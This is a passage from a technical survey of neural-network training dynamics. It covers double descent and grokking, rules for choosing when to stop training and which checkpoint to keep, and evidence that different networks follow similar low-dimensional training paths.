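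Stephenson and Lee remove double descent by finishing the last layer's training at once instead of slowing it. At any checkpoint, they keep the earlier layers and use an approximate formula to replace the last layer's weights with those that endless training of that layer would produce. ResNet-18 then showed no double descent at any label-noise level they tried, from 0% to 40%. Test error was lower than in ordinary training when some labels were random, and about the same when all were clean. Slowing the last layer and finishing it at once can both work if double descent arises because that layer learns at a different pace from the others, since either change removes its separate error curve. Replacing the weights also avoids waiting for the second descent, which was very slow in ordinary training.

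They also tested whether the late descent comes from useful features that the model learns slowly. Keeping only the 100 strongest principal components of the training images, which hold 90% of the variance, removed the double descent. It also raised the test error, as one would expect if the discarded components contained useful information.

### Grokking

Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported grokking in 2022. They trained a small two-layer transformer, the kind of network used for language models, to add pairs of numbers modulo 97, where sums wrap around to zero at 97. They used half of the 9,409 possible pairs for training. The network soon answered every training example correctly but still failed on most of the held-out pairs. Much later in training, its accuracy on those pairs rose sharply. Stopping when the validation score levelled off would have kept a network that had done little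 more than memorise its training examples.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that the same delay can occur in ridge regression, without any neural network. They consider a linear model with more weights than examples, noiseless answers, random starting weights and weight decay of strength λ. In a direction where the training inputs don't vary, the training loss has no slope, so only weight decay acts on the coefficient:

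w(t) = w(0) e^(−λt).

The training error doesn't depend on these coefficients and falls quickly. New inputs do vary in the corresponding directions, so the random starting weights spoil the predictions until weight decay has removed those weights. Halving λ doubles the time this takes but barely changes the time needed to fit the training data.

In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues used 100 examples, 1,000 weights, a step size of 1 and a weight decay of λ = 0.0001. Their bound implies that the training error drops below 0.01 within roughly 1,500 steps. The weight directions that the training data don't cover initially add about 0.9 to the test error. This contribution shrinks as e^(−2λt), so the test error takes about 23,000 steps to reach 0.01. With a tenth of the weight decay, it would take about 230,000.

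This is a weaker form of generalisation than in the addition task. The inputs are scaled so that a model with all its weights at zero would have a test error of only 0.001, well below the threshold. The experiment therefore measures how long training takes to remove bad starting weights, and the model doesn't need to discover a rule. Xu and colleagues saw a similar dependence on λ in two-layer networks, but their target function was zero everywhere. They also point out that a run without weight decay that starts from zero ends at the solution their slow runs approach, so in this setting a better starting point would remove the delay.

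Test accuracy can rise long after training accuracy even without weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, study a classifier with one informative feature, which gives the label exactly but has a small size ε, and d features of pure noise. The model multiplies the informative feature by the product of two trained numbers, which makes that feature slow to learn. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, the noise features quickly account for about 90% of the variation in the training labels, which already gives high training accuracy. Only the remaining 10% drives the learning of the informative feature, which takes a time of order 1/(0.1ε), or about 1,000 for ε = 0.01. Test accuracy then rises.

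Too much weight decay prevents this. The informative feature's final contribution is 1 − λ/(0.1ε), or zero if that is negative, so with ε = 0.01 a decay of only 0.001 cancels it. If there are more noise features than examples, the noise features can then fit every label without the informative feature, so it is not learned and test accuracy ends at chance.

The choice of training examples can also determine whether grokking occurs. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) repeated the addition experiment but always put mirrored pairs, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, together in either the training or the validation data. The network, the optimiser and the number of training examples stayed the same, but validation accuracy remained low in all ten repetitions. If order is ignored, the training half covers about three quarters of the distinct pairs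 under a random split, but only half under the mirrored split. The random split covers more because a pair counts as covered when either order is in the training data. Grokking gradually returned as they divided more of the mirrored pairs between the training and validation data.

Tian and colleagues explain grokking by the partial overlap between two regions of weights, one with low training loss and one with low validation loss. A run first enters the region of low training loss and only later drifts into the overlap. With more training data the two regions overlap more, and the delay disappears. Their mirrored split shows that a model can also stay outside the overlap for the whole run, so training longer doesn't guarantee improvement.

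### Is grokking a practical concern?

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that grokking is rarely a concern in practice. Most examples come from small algorithmic data sets, and the effect weakens as the data grow. In other kinds of data, researchers have mostly produced it by starting from greatly enlarged weights. It also looks sudden partly because researchers plot accuracy, which can jump while the loss changes gradually. The paper adds that double descent in network size generally doesn't appear when developers measure how performance scales, and attributes this to ordinary regularisation, including early stopping. In the ridge regression proof, the long delay requires large random starting weights and very weak weight decay, which supports the paper's view of grokking. Xu and colleagues likewise conclude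 that grokking is "not an inherent failure mode of deep learning".

The main challenge to this view comes from language models. Most see each document about once during pre-training, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text, so they have little chance to memorise by repetition. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

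Li and colleagues report "local" grokking, in which test accuracy for groups of similar training texts and test questions rose well after the training loss had levelled off. The delay was longer for harder material. They found no single moment at which the model as a whole began to generalise. The study's design produces part of this pattern, because they grouped the test questions by the step from which the model answered them correctly for the rest of the run, so each group's accuracy had to jump at that step. A low loss on a text also doesn't prove memorisation, because in single-pass training the loss can be low before the model has seen the text.

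Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the improvement came from pre-training, and that the study has no validation split. They built a substitute for a validation split using a grammar test in which a model should give "Raymond is selling this sketch" a higher probability than "Raymond is selling this sketches". They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps and counted a test item as exposed if its key phrase, such as "this sketch", appeared word for word in the training text.

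For five of the six grammatical patterns that qualified, the 60-million-weight models reached 80% accuracy on exposed items 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the others. The sixth showed no lag. Randomly splitting each pattern's items 1,000 times into groups of the same sizes did not reproduce the lag. The random splits control for group size but not for difficulty. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which could make them easier for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

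The result also covers only some of the 67 patterns in the test, because Muckatira and colleagues excluded those that the models learned too early or never learned well, along with others that did not suit the method. Exposure to a phrase is a poor measure of exposure to the grammatical rule, which the models will have met in many other sentences. The models improved on familiar phrases slightly before they improved on unfamiliar ones, a much milder effect than the long plateau in modular addition. Neither study shows a large language model whose performance stays flat for most of a run and then jumps.

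Jeffares and van der Schaar cite work in which robustness to deliberately altered inputs and accuracy on data unlike the training data kept improving after the validation score levelled off. A stopping rule based only on that score would miss both improvements.

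## How the stopping point is chosen

The best stopping times in the theory depend on the true weights, which are unknown, so most practitioners use a validation set instead. Other rules use only the training data, but they require knowing something else, such as how noisy the answers are.

### Patience and the best checkpoint

Most major machine-learning libraries offer the same procedure:

1. Set aside some labelled examples as a validation set and train on the rest.
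2. At regular intervals, often once per epoch, score the current model on the validation set.
3. If the score is the best so far, save a copy of the model and set a counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
4. When the counter reaches a fixed limit, called the patience, stop training and return the saved copy.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, distinguish stopping with patience from post-hoc selection, where developers train for the full planned time and then pick the best checkpoint. In post-hoc selection, a misleading score can only cause a poor choice among the available checkpoints, but with patience it can also end the run before the model reaches its best checkpoint.

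Longer patience takes more computing time but lets the run continue through temporary rises in the error. In the earlier example of epoch-wise double descent, any patience shorter than ten units of training time would have returned the model at the first, higher minimum. Because patience is measured in evaluations, its length in training time also depends on the interval between them. A patience of five evaluations lasts five epochs if the model is evaluated every epoch, but 500 steps if it is evaluated every 100 steps.

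Many versions also ignore improvements below a minimum size, so tiny gains do not prolong the run. *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances* (2026), a study of cloud cover, sets this minimum as a fixed fraction of the validation loss after 50 preliminary iterations. The rule then behaves nearly the same whatever the units of the loss.

A small validation set gives noisy scores, but a large one leaves fewer examples for training (Vardasbi, de Rijke and Dehghani, 2022, *Intersection of Parallels as an Early Stopping Criterion*). In linear regression, holding out a fifth of the examples raises the variance of each fully fitted coefficient by a quarter. If the training labels are unreliable, the validation labels usually are too, which makes the scores a poorer guide to when to stop.

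### Why the winning score is too high

The highest validation score tends to overestimate a model's true performance, and the overestimate grows with the number of checkpoints compared. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the highest score is on average about 1.5 points too high. With 100 checkpoints, it is about 2.5 points too high.

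Checkpoints from one run get many of the same examples right, so they share part of the sampling error in their scores, and that part does not affect their ranking. The rest can still be large. If two equally accurate checkpoints differ on 10% of the n examples, one being right and the other wrong, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/n), or 1.8 percentage points for 300 examples.

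Noise also leads to worse choices. Let the true performance of the checkpoints vary with standard deviation τ and the random errors with standard deviation σ, both normally distributed and independent. The winner's true lead over the average checkpoint is then, on average, only a share

τ²/(τ² + σ²)

of its apparent lead. With ten checkpoints, τ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the winner appears to lead by 1.7 points but really leads by 0.34, while the best checkpoint leads by 0.77. Four times as many validation examples would halve σ. The apparent lead would then fall to 1.1 points, and the true lead would rise to 0.54. A fresh test set corrects the overstated score, but it cannot improve the choice.

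### Stopping at the noise level

The discrepancy principle, which goes back to the mathematician Vladimir Morozov, needs no validation set. If the recorded answers contain noise of variance σ², even the true weights leave an average squared error of about σ² on the training data. A model that fits more closely than that is probably fitting noise. The rule therefore stops training at the first step where

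‖y − Xβ‖² ≤ nσ².

Ziebell, Miftachov and colleagues (2025), in *EarlyStopping*, a survey that accompanies a Python package, explain why this is a sensible moment. For several methods, the expected value of the left-hand side is

squared bias − variance + nσ²,

where bias and variance are those of the predictions, summed over the training examples. It reaches nσ² when the squared bias has fallen to the level of the variance. At this balance, the total error is at most about twice the lowest on the path. Any earlier model has at least as much bias and any later one at least as much variance, so no model's error can be below half the total at the balance.

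The identity is exact for methods that fit one direction completely before starting the next. Gradient descent fits many directions partially, and each direction with fitted share g lowers the expected residual by 2g(1 − g)σ² more than the identity gives. The rule therefore tends to stop gradient descent somewhat before the balance point.

The user must know σ² accurately. With n = 1,000 examples, the threshold is 1,000σ², and a 10% error in σ² moves it by 100σ². A model with ten effective parameters has a total variance of at most 10σ², so such an error could make it impossible to find where bias and variance balance. The guarantee that Ziebell and colleagues describe requires the threshold to be accurate to within about √n·σ², or roughly 3% in this case.

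Even when σ² is known exactly, the total squared noise in 1,000 answers varies around 1,000σ² with a standard deviation of about 45σ². If the best model has far fewer than √n effective parameters, this variation can make the discrepancy principle stop training much too late. Ziebell and colleagues report that no rule that decides step by step can be optimal in such cases. They propose training until the discrepancy principle is met, then choosing among the models computed so far with the Akaike information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises complexity. This avoids computing the rest of the path.

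The stopping rule in Wu and colleagues' analysis of logistic regression works the same way, except that it uses the loss of a good set of weights instead of the noise level.

### The noise level with stochastic gradient descent

In stochastic gradient descent, the random choice of examples disturbs the residual that the discrepancy principle monitors. For the plain version of the method, earlier guarantees established that the rule eventually stops training, but not how accurate the stopped model is. Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*, supply the missing bound for steps of constant size. Their rule stops at the first step where

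‖y − Xβ‖ ≤ C√n·δ.

Here δ is a known upper limit on the root-mean-square noise, and C is a safety factor above 1. Let ν be half the step size times the average squared length of the inputs, multiplied by a factor of at least 1 that is larger when the main directions in the data depend on a few examples. The theorem requires ν to be at most 1/4 and C to exceed 1/(1 − ν), which is about 1.14 for ν = 1/8 and 1.33 for ν = 1/4.

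The safety factor compensates for the random choice of examples, which can raise the expected squared residual by a factor of up to about 1/(1 − ν). If the threshold is below this raised level, the rule can stop training only when the residual dips below the threshold by chance. Using simulated data in which 94% of the noise lay in directions the model could not fit, Jahn and colleagues found that a safety factor barely above 1 could greatly delay stopping or prevent it before the simulation ended.

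With a large enough C, the expected squared error of the weights at the stopping point is at most a constant times

ρ^(2/(2r+1)) · δ^(4r/(2r+1)),

where ρ is the size of the signal and r measures how strongly it is concentrated in high-variance directions. The constant depends on the step size and on how evenly the directions spread over the examples. No method can guarantee a better rate against worst-case noise, provided that the data contain a direction of suitable variance. At r = 0.2, halving the noise lowers the bound by about a third. The user needs to know δ and choose a small enough step, but does not need to know r or ρ.

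The theorem also assumes that the variance of the i-th direction falls at least as fast as i^(−β) for some β above 1, and that 2r is below 1 − 1/β. For β = 2, r must be below 0.25. Well-tuned ridge regression also achieves the best rate throughout this range, so the theorem does not cover the concentrated signals on which early stopping has its largest advantage over ridge.

In an earlier version of the work, the researchers compared stochastic gradient descent with full-batch gradient descent on a standard test problem, using the same stopping rule for both. Stochastic gradient descent reached the same accuracy while reading 42 to 45 times fewer rows of data, but it did not do so on a smoother signal that clearly violated the condition on r. Checking the residual also requires computation over all n examples. Jahn and colleagues reduce this computation by calculating the products between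 all pairs of inputs once, after which each update of the residual takes only about n operations.

### Reading the gradients and the weights

Developers of neural networks rarely know the noise level, so some stopping rules use other signs from the training run. Forouzesh and Thiran, whose work Vardasbi and colleagues review, measure how a gradient step on one batch of examples affects another batch, and stop training after the mismatch between the batches has increased several times.

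Vardasbi and colleagues train two copies of a model from different random starts. In a linear model with more weights than examples, the two weight vectors begin almost perpendicular and then turn towards the same solution. The researchers stop training when the angle between the vectors levels off. They hypothesise that both copies have by then learned the general patterns, and that further training adds only peculiarities of the training set. For deeper networks, they compare the last layers after correcting for the different features those layers receive. The rule doubles the computation needed for training. Averaged over a wide range of step sizes, it gave better test results than competing rules in almost all cases, on images with noisy labels and on search-ranking data.

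*GRADSTOP* (Jamshidi, Seppäläinen and colleagues, 2025) picks a model from the training path whose loss matches that of a typical random draw from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that gives the probability of every setting of the weights in light of the data. If the loss, summed over the examples, is a negative log-probability, the posterior is proportional to e^(−loss). The end of training is then the posterior's peak, but a typical draw lies some way from it. With d weights and a loss that is quadratic near its minimum, the loss of a typical draw is about d/2 above the minimum.

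The method estimates the distance without knowing where the minimum is. Let g be the average gradient over the n examples and Σ the covariance matrix of the individual gradients. Under the quadratic approximation, twice the gap in loss is close to

z = n gᵀΣ⁻¹g.

The number z is large while the examples' gradients point in similar directions, and it shrinks to zero at the minimum, where the gradients cancel. For random draws from the posterior, z follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of weights. The credibility of a model is the probability that such a draw has a larger z. One version of GradStop picks a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the model with the closest credibility. The version in the main comparisons stops once the credibility exceeds 0.1. This happens when z falls below about 16 with 10 weights, or about 10,180 with 10,000 weights,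 so the exact threshold matters little in large models.

Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, in the talk *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference*, also connect stopping with the posterior. Random starting weights have a broad, known distribution, which gradient descent gradually squeezes towards points of low loss. Stopping early amounts to choosing the intermediate distribution that best approximates the posterior. Their score for each moment is −L + S, where L is the negative log-probability of the data and the weights together, and S is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of its spread. For a step size η and a matrix H of second derivatives of L, each step changes S by

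log|det(I − ηH)|.

A single run is enough to estimate the score. When the steps are small, L falls at a rate of ‖∇L‖² and S falls at a rate of tr(H), the sum of the curvatures. The score therefore peaks when ‖∇L‖² has dropped to tr(H).

In linear regression with more examples (n) than weights (d) and equal input variance in every direction, this rule and the two before it nearly agree. Fully fitting the weights leaves an expected squared residual of (n − d)σ², and a typical posterior draw raises it by dσ² to nσ², which is the threshold of the discrepancy principle. With equal curvatures, the peak of Maclaurin and colleagues' score also falls at z = d.

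In regression, Maclaurin and colleagues' score requires a known noise level σ, because the squared error becomes a log-probability only after division by 2σ². GradStop, by Jamshidi and colleagues, does not require it, because multiplying the loss by a constant c multiplies the gradient g by c and the gradient covariance Σ by c², and the two changes cancel in z. However, GradStop needs every example's gradient at every check, and it assumes that the loss is close to quadratic and that the model describes the data well. If there are more weights than examples, Σ has no inverse, so Jamshidi and colleagues blend it with a multiple of the identity matrix.

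One experiment compared GradStop with early stopping on a 20% validation set, using three small medical data sets and ten random repetitions. The table gives the average test losses.

| Data and model | End of training | Validation set | GradStop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, logistic regression | 1.47 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Heart disease, neural network | 2.18 | 1.26 | 1.52 |
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
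| Diabetes, neural network | 1.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Hepatitis, logistic regression | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Hepatitis, neural network | 2.76 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

GradStop had the lower loss in three of the six cases, and stopping with a validation set had the lower loss in the other three. Most of the differences are no larger than the variation between repetitions. For the neural networks, both methods were far better than full training.

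Maclaurin and colleagues report more limited success. Their score gave a stopping point for a network that predicts house prices. When they used it to choose the size of a network for handwritten digits, cross-validation did better. Their method requires the curvature at every step and does not cover training with momentum. It also exaggerates the harm of long training, because the entropy falls without limit while the predictions become no worse than those of a fully fitted model.

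### When loss and accuracy disagree

A developer who uses a validation set must also decide what to measure on it, because validation loss can rise while accuracy improves. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on 85 of 100 examples and 0.4 on the other 15. Its accuracy is 85% and its average logistic loss is 0.57. If further training raises the probability to 0.99 on 90 examples and lowers it to 0.001 on the other ten, accuracy rises to 90%, but the loss rises to 0.70 because the model is confidently wrong on those ten.

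Apicella and colleagues tested several criteria with small networks on 26 tabular data sets and with the residual network ResNet-50 on two image data sets. They measured how far the test performance of the chosen checkpoint fell short of the best in the full run. No criterion was best in every setting. In post-hoc selection, choosing by the measure of interest, such as accuracy, often did at least as well as choosing by a loss. With patience, choosing by such a measure could give a larger shortfall than using a loss. Accuracy on a modest validation set changes in steps and can stay level for several epochs while the loss is still falling, so a patience rule based on accuracy may stop training too soon.

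In language models, validation loss and task success can disagree sharply about which checkpoint is best. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) fine-tuned models to act as agents by imitating a teacher model's demonstrations. In 10 of 11 runs, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch, while the checkpoint that solved the most development tasks always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. Part of that difference is due to chance, because the same development tasks were used to pick the best checkpoint and to measure the difference.

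### Does selection beat keeping the last checkpoint?

A method that selects better checkpoints than the loss does is useful only if those checkpoints also beat the last one, which requires no selection. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) made both comparisons in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Their main collection contains 75 fine-tuning runs of open language models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, trained on about 2,700 examples of mathematics or common-sense reasoning. Each run saved 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints.

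The median gap in test accuracy between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points, which suggests that the choice of checkpoint could matter a great deal. But choosing by validation loss gave models 0.76 points less accurate than the last checkpoint (95% interval 0.22 to 1.32).

For 60 of the mathematical runs, Chang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a checkpoint, using validation sets of different sizes. The first picks the checkpoint whose generated answers are most accurate. The second picks the checkpoint that most often gives the most common answer among all the checkpoints, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The third picks the checkpoint with the lowest loss. The table shows the average test accuracy of the chosen checkpoint minus that of the last one, in percentage points.

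| Validation examples | Generated answers | Agreement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.31 | −0.14 | −0.75 |
| 64 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.74 |
| 128 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| 256 | −0.07 | +0.09 | −0.69 |
| 305 to 313 | +0.01 | +0.15 | −0.70 |

With the full validation set, choosing by generated answers beat choosing by loss by 0.71 points (interval 0.25 to 1.22) and beat the last checkpoint by 0.01 points (interval −0.33 to +0.35). Choosing by agreement beat choosing by loss by 0.85 points and the last checkpoint by 0.15, but the interval for the 0.15-point gain also includes zero. Chang and colleagues treat intervals that include zero as inconclusive, not as evidence that the methods are equal. However, the intervals make an average gain over the last checkpoint of more than about a third of a point unlikely in these runs.

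The two signals based on answers choose better checkpoints when there are more validation examples, as expected if noise is their main weakness. Choosing by loss hardly improves with more examples, which suggests that it reliably selects a checkpoint that is good at something other than answering correctly. Accuracy covers only part of a model's behaviour, so equally accurate checkpoints may still differ in other ways.

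Chang and colleagues also tested how much of the apparent gain from selection is luck. For each of the 75 runs, they split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. Over 200 random splits, the chosen checkpoint was on average 1.33 points better than the last one on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half.

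They repeated the comparison with 12 new runs on common-sense questions, fixing the procedure before training. With 1,024 validation questions, choosing the checkpoint by its generated answers beat choosing it by loss by 1.05 points, but beat using the last checkpoint by only 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.22. The pattern was less clear in 12 runs on mathematical questions with a larger validation set, also of 1,024 questions. Choosing by generated answers was 0.35 points better than using the last checkpoint and 0.45 better than choosing by loss, and both intervals included zero.

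Results also varied widely around these averages. In the 60 mathematical runs, which cover 19 combinations of model and training set-up, choosing a checkpoint by generated answers beat the last checkpoint in 9 combinations and lost to it in 10. All the main runs shrank the step size steadily towards zero, which probably makes the last checkpoint a strong choice because the model changes little late in such a run. The results may not carry over to long runs with constant steps, or to runs that overfit badly. When checkpoints are this hard to tell apart, a developer could also keep several.

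### Validation loss in pre-training

Validation loss is a better guide in some pre-training runs. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,000 language models with 150 million to 1.43 billion weights on a small Arabic corpus, with or without added English text. The corpus had 200 million tokens in the main experiments, and training repeated it up to 100 times, so the models could overfit. The researchers kept the step size constant and tested checkpoints on school science questions in both languages.

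In about 700 bilingual runs, the checkpoint with the lowest Arabic validation loss was nearly as accurate as the best one in the same run. The median shortfall was 0.21 percentage points on the Arabic questions and 0.13 on the English ones. If anything, these figures overstate the true shortfall, because the best checkpoint's score is the highest of many noisy scores. The accuracies of the selected and best checkpoints had correlations of 0.97 and 0.98, but these are less useful than the shortfalls because they partly reflect the large differences between runs.

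The loss was a weaker guide in runs with only Arabic text. The average shortfall on Arabic questions was 2.1 points, compared with 0.6 in bilingual runs, and accuracy peaked after the lowest loss 84% of the time. Chance may account for part of the shortfall, because these models scored only 30% to 35% on the Arabic questions, where guessing gives 25%. In the largest Arabic-only model with the standard settings, the loss was lowest after 7 of 100 repetitions, so even a chance peak in accuracy would most likely come later.

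Comparing different runs by their lowest loss was misleading about their accuracy. At 1.43 billion weights, a model trained on a billion tokens of Arabic had a loss of 2.51 and a peak accuracy of 38.4% on the Arabic questions. A bilingual model trained with only 200 million Arabic tokens had a higher loss, 2.69, but its peak accuracy was also higher, at 40.0%. Jeha and colleagues suggest that English text supplies factual knowledge that the Arabic validation text barely tests.

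## How models along one training path differ

Two checkpoints with the same validation score can be nearly the same model or very different ones. Common measures of the distance between models can lead to opposite conclusions about which is the case.

### Three measures of distance

The simplest measure of how two checkpoints differ is the distance between their weights, ‖θ − θ′‖, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the weights θ of one and θ′ of the other. Computing it requires no data, but both models must have the same architecture so that every weight has a counterpart.

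One can instead compare the probabilities that two models predict for the same N examples. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, use the Bhattacharyya distance. If the models give class c the probabilities pᵢ(c) and qᵢ(c) on example i, the distance is

d = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln Σ_c √(pᵢ(c) qᵢ(c)).

The distance between two models is zero when their predictions are identical and grows as they favour different classes. The distance between a model and the correct labels is half the model's cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss extended to several classes).

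Disagreement is the share of examples on which two models give different answers. Since models sometimes agree by chance, researchers often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (a − e)/(1 − e),

where a is the observed share of agreement and e is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

Suppose one model gives the first of two classes a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4. They predict different classes, but the Bhattacharyya distance between their predictions is only 0.02. If the second model gives 0.99 instead, they predict the same class, but the distance is 0.18, about nine times as large. Disagreement therefore doesn't measure changes in confidence that leave the predicted class the same, while the Bhattacharyya distance gives little weight to a change of class when both models' probabilities are close to 0.5.

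### Weights and predictions can move separately

In linear regression, changing the coefficient of a direction with variance s by Δ changes the predictions by sΔ² in mean square. A coefficient in a direction with variance 0.0001 must therefore change a hundred times as much as one in a direction with variance 1 to have the same effect. In *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) compare this with "sloppy" models in systems biology, where some rate constants can vary by many orders of magnitude with almost no effect on the fit.

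Some changes to a neural network's weights have no effect on its predictions. A common type of hidden unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every prediction the same. So does swapping two hidden units together with their weights.

A tiny change in weights can also have a large effect on a network's output. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, 0.01 and 100. Raising the smaller weight by 0.01 doubles the output, while raising the larger one by 0.01 changes it by only 0.01%. The predicted classes are especially sensitive to changes in the output when many examples lie close to the boundary between two classes.

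The sensitivity of the predictions to each weight also changes during training, so a path confined to a few directions in weight space can have predictions that vary in many directions, as Mao and colleagues (2023) point out. The opposite happened in their experiments on image classifiers. For networks with the same architecture but different random starts, no small set of directions captured the variation in the weights, and the share captured by the top few directions fell in proportion to the number of starts. The predictions of the same networks varied in far fewer directions.

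### Many networks, similar paths

Predictions, unlike weights, can be compared across architectures. Mao and colleagues trained 2,296 configurations on the ten-class CIFAR-10 images, varying the architecture, size (0.3 million to 44 million weights), optimiser, step size, weight decay and random initialisation. Saving each network about 70 times during training gave 151,407 models. Each model is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions, because it assigns nine free probabilities to each of 50,000 training images.

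To find out how many of these dimensions the paths use, the researchers computed the matrix D of Bhattacharyya distances between all pairs of the m models. They then centred it:

W = −½LDL, with L = I − (1/m)J,

where J is the m × m matrix of ones. Each eigenvector of W supplies one coordinate for every model, scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue λ. With all the coordinates, the squared distances between points reproduce D exactly. Some eigenvalues are negative because these distances do not fit exactly into ordinary space, and their coordinates subtract from the squared distance instead of adding to it. Keeping only the k eigenvalues of largest size gives a picture in k dimensions, whose accuracy is the "explained stress":

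1 − √(Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ₖ₎ λⱼ² / Σⱼ λⱼ²).

Three dimensions explained 76% of the stress and 50 dimensions explained 98%. On the test images, the figures were 63% and 95%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the figures were 84% and 96% on training images.

Because the measure squares the eigenvalues, it gives little weight to dimensions with small eigenvalues, even when there are many of them. With one eigenvalue of 1 and 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.001, a single dimension would have an explained stress of 90%, although the small eigenvalues add up to ten times the large one. The result therefore describes the broad shape of the paths, and small differences between models could still be spread over many dimensions.

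Networks also train at different speeds, so Mao and colleagues compared paths at equal progress. Progress is 0 for a model that gives every class the same probability and 1 for a model that is certain of every correct label. They placed other models on this scale by finding the nearest point on the shortest curve between those two extremes.

Architecture had the largest effect on the path, followed by the choice of optimiser and batch size. Weight decay and random initialisation made little difference. A large residual network followed nearly the same path as a small one but advanced further in the same number of steps. Some networks were first fitted to random labels and so began far from the usual starting point, but their paths quickly merged with the others once training on the true labels began.

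The paths are similar but not identical. Among the convolutional architectures, the average distance between models at equal progress was about 0.1, compared with a distance of 1.15 from equal probabilities to certainty about the correct labels. None of the paths followed the shortest curve, along which every image improves at the same rate. Mao and colleagues suggest that the networks fit the same easy images first and the same hard ones last.

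### Why the paths use few dimensions

Deep networks can fit even random labels, so limited flexibility cannot explain why their predictions fall within a narrow range. Mao and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the task, using an exact analysis of linear regression with more weights than examples.

At each step, gradient descent with step size η shrinks the training error along a direction of variance s to 1 − ηs times its previous value. The initial error comes partly from the target values, which are the same in every run, and partly from the random starting weights.

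If the starting weights are close to zero, every run begins with almost the same errors and follows almost the same curve. This curve lies mostly in a few dimensions. Mao and colleagues prove that if the largest variance is 10,000 times the smallest, the eleventh-largest dimension contributes at most about 5% as much as the largest, however long training lasts. In their experiments, the contributions fell about twice as fast as the theorem guarantees.

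Random starting weights make the runs differ. If the starting weights have variance σ₀², the squared error they cause in a direction starts at σ₀²s on average and decays over a time proportional to 1/s. The factors of s cancel when this error is summed over the run, so each direction that the run has fully fitted adds about σ₀²/2η to the total. A longer run fits more directions, so its models can differ along more dimensions.

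In the analysis, three conditions favour a low-dimensional set of paths: variances that fall quickly from one direction to the next, starting weights that are small compared with the true weights, and a limited number of steps. These conditions interact. Over a wide range of settings, fewer than three dimensions hold 95% of the variance once the true weights are about nine times as large as the starting ones.

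Linear models trained on CIFAR-10 images give some reason to apply this to deep networks, because coordinates built from them alone also represented the distances between the nonlinear networks well. But the proof covers only squared error and models that do not learn their own features, and the paths of the linear and nonlinear models still differed visibly. An experiment in the 2023 paper shows that quickly falling variances are not essential. On artificial data with equal variance in all directions, ten dimensions still explained 87% of the stress when the networks started from nearly equal probabilities.

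### Simple patterns first

A shared path means that networks pass through similar predictions in a similar order. Much of the evidence suggests that simple patterns come first. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested this by measuring how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for. Let F be the network's answers, L the linear classifier's answers and Y the correct labels. Their measure is

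I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L).

The first term is the information that the network's predictions give about the labels. The second is the information they add about the labels when the linear classifier's predictions are already known.

In one task, networks had to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When a network first performed as well as the linear classifier, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's performance. A random classifier with the same accuracy accounted for 31%. The researchers chose the linear classifier that best matched the network at that point, which probably raised the 80% somewhat. They saw the same pattern in other tasks, where they used the single best linear classifier.

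The linear part's contribution stayed level even after the network had fitted all its training examples. The researchers also found that simpler convolutional networks accounted for the early performance of an 18-layer network, although the stages were less distinct.

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposed that networks first use the simplest statistics of their inputs. For images, these are the average value of each pixel, then how pairs of pixels vary together. Belrose, Pope and colleagues tested this in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) by training networks on real images and showing them altered ones, such as aeroplane images whose averages and pairwise statistics had been changed to match those of birds. After about 1,000 of 65,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of such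 images to the class whose statistics they had been given, compared with a chance level of 10%. Later in training, accuracy on images that shared only these simple statistics with a class often fell below chance.

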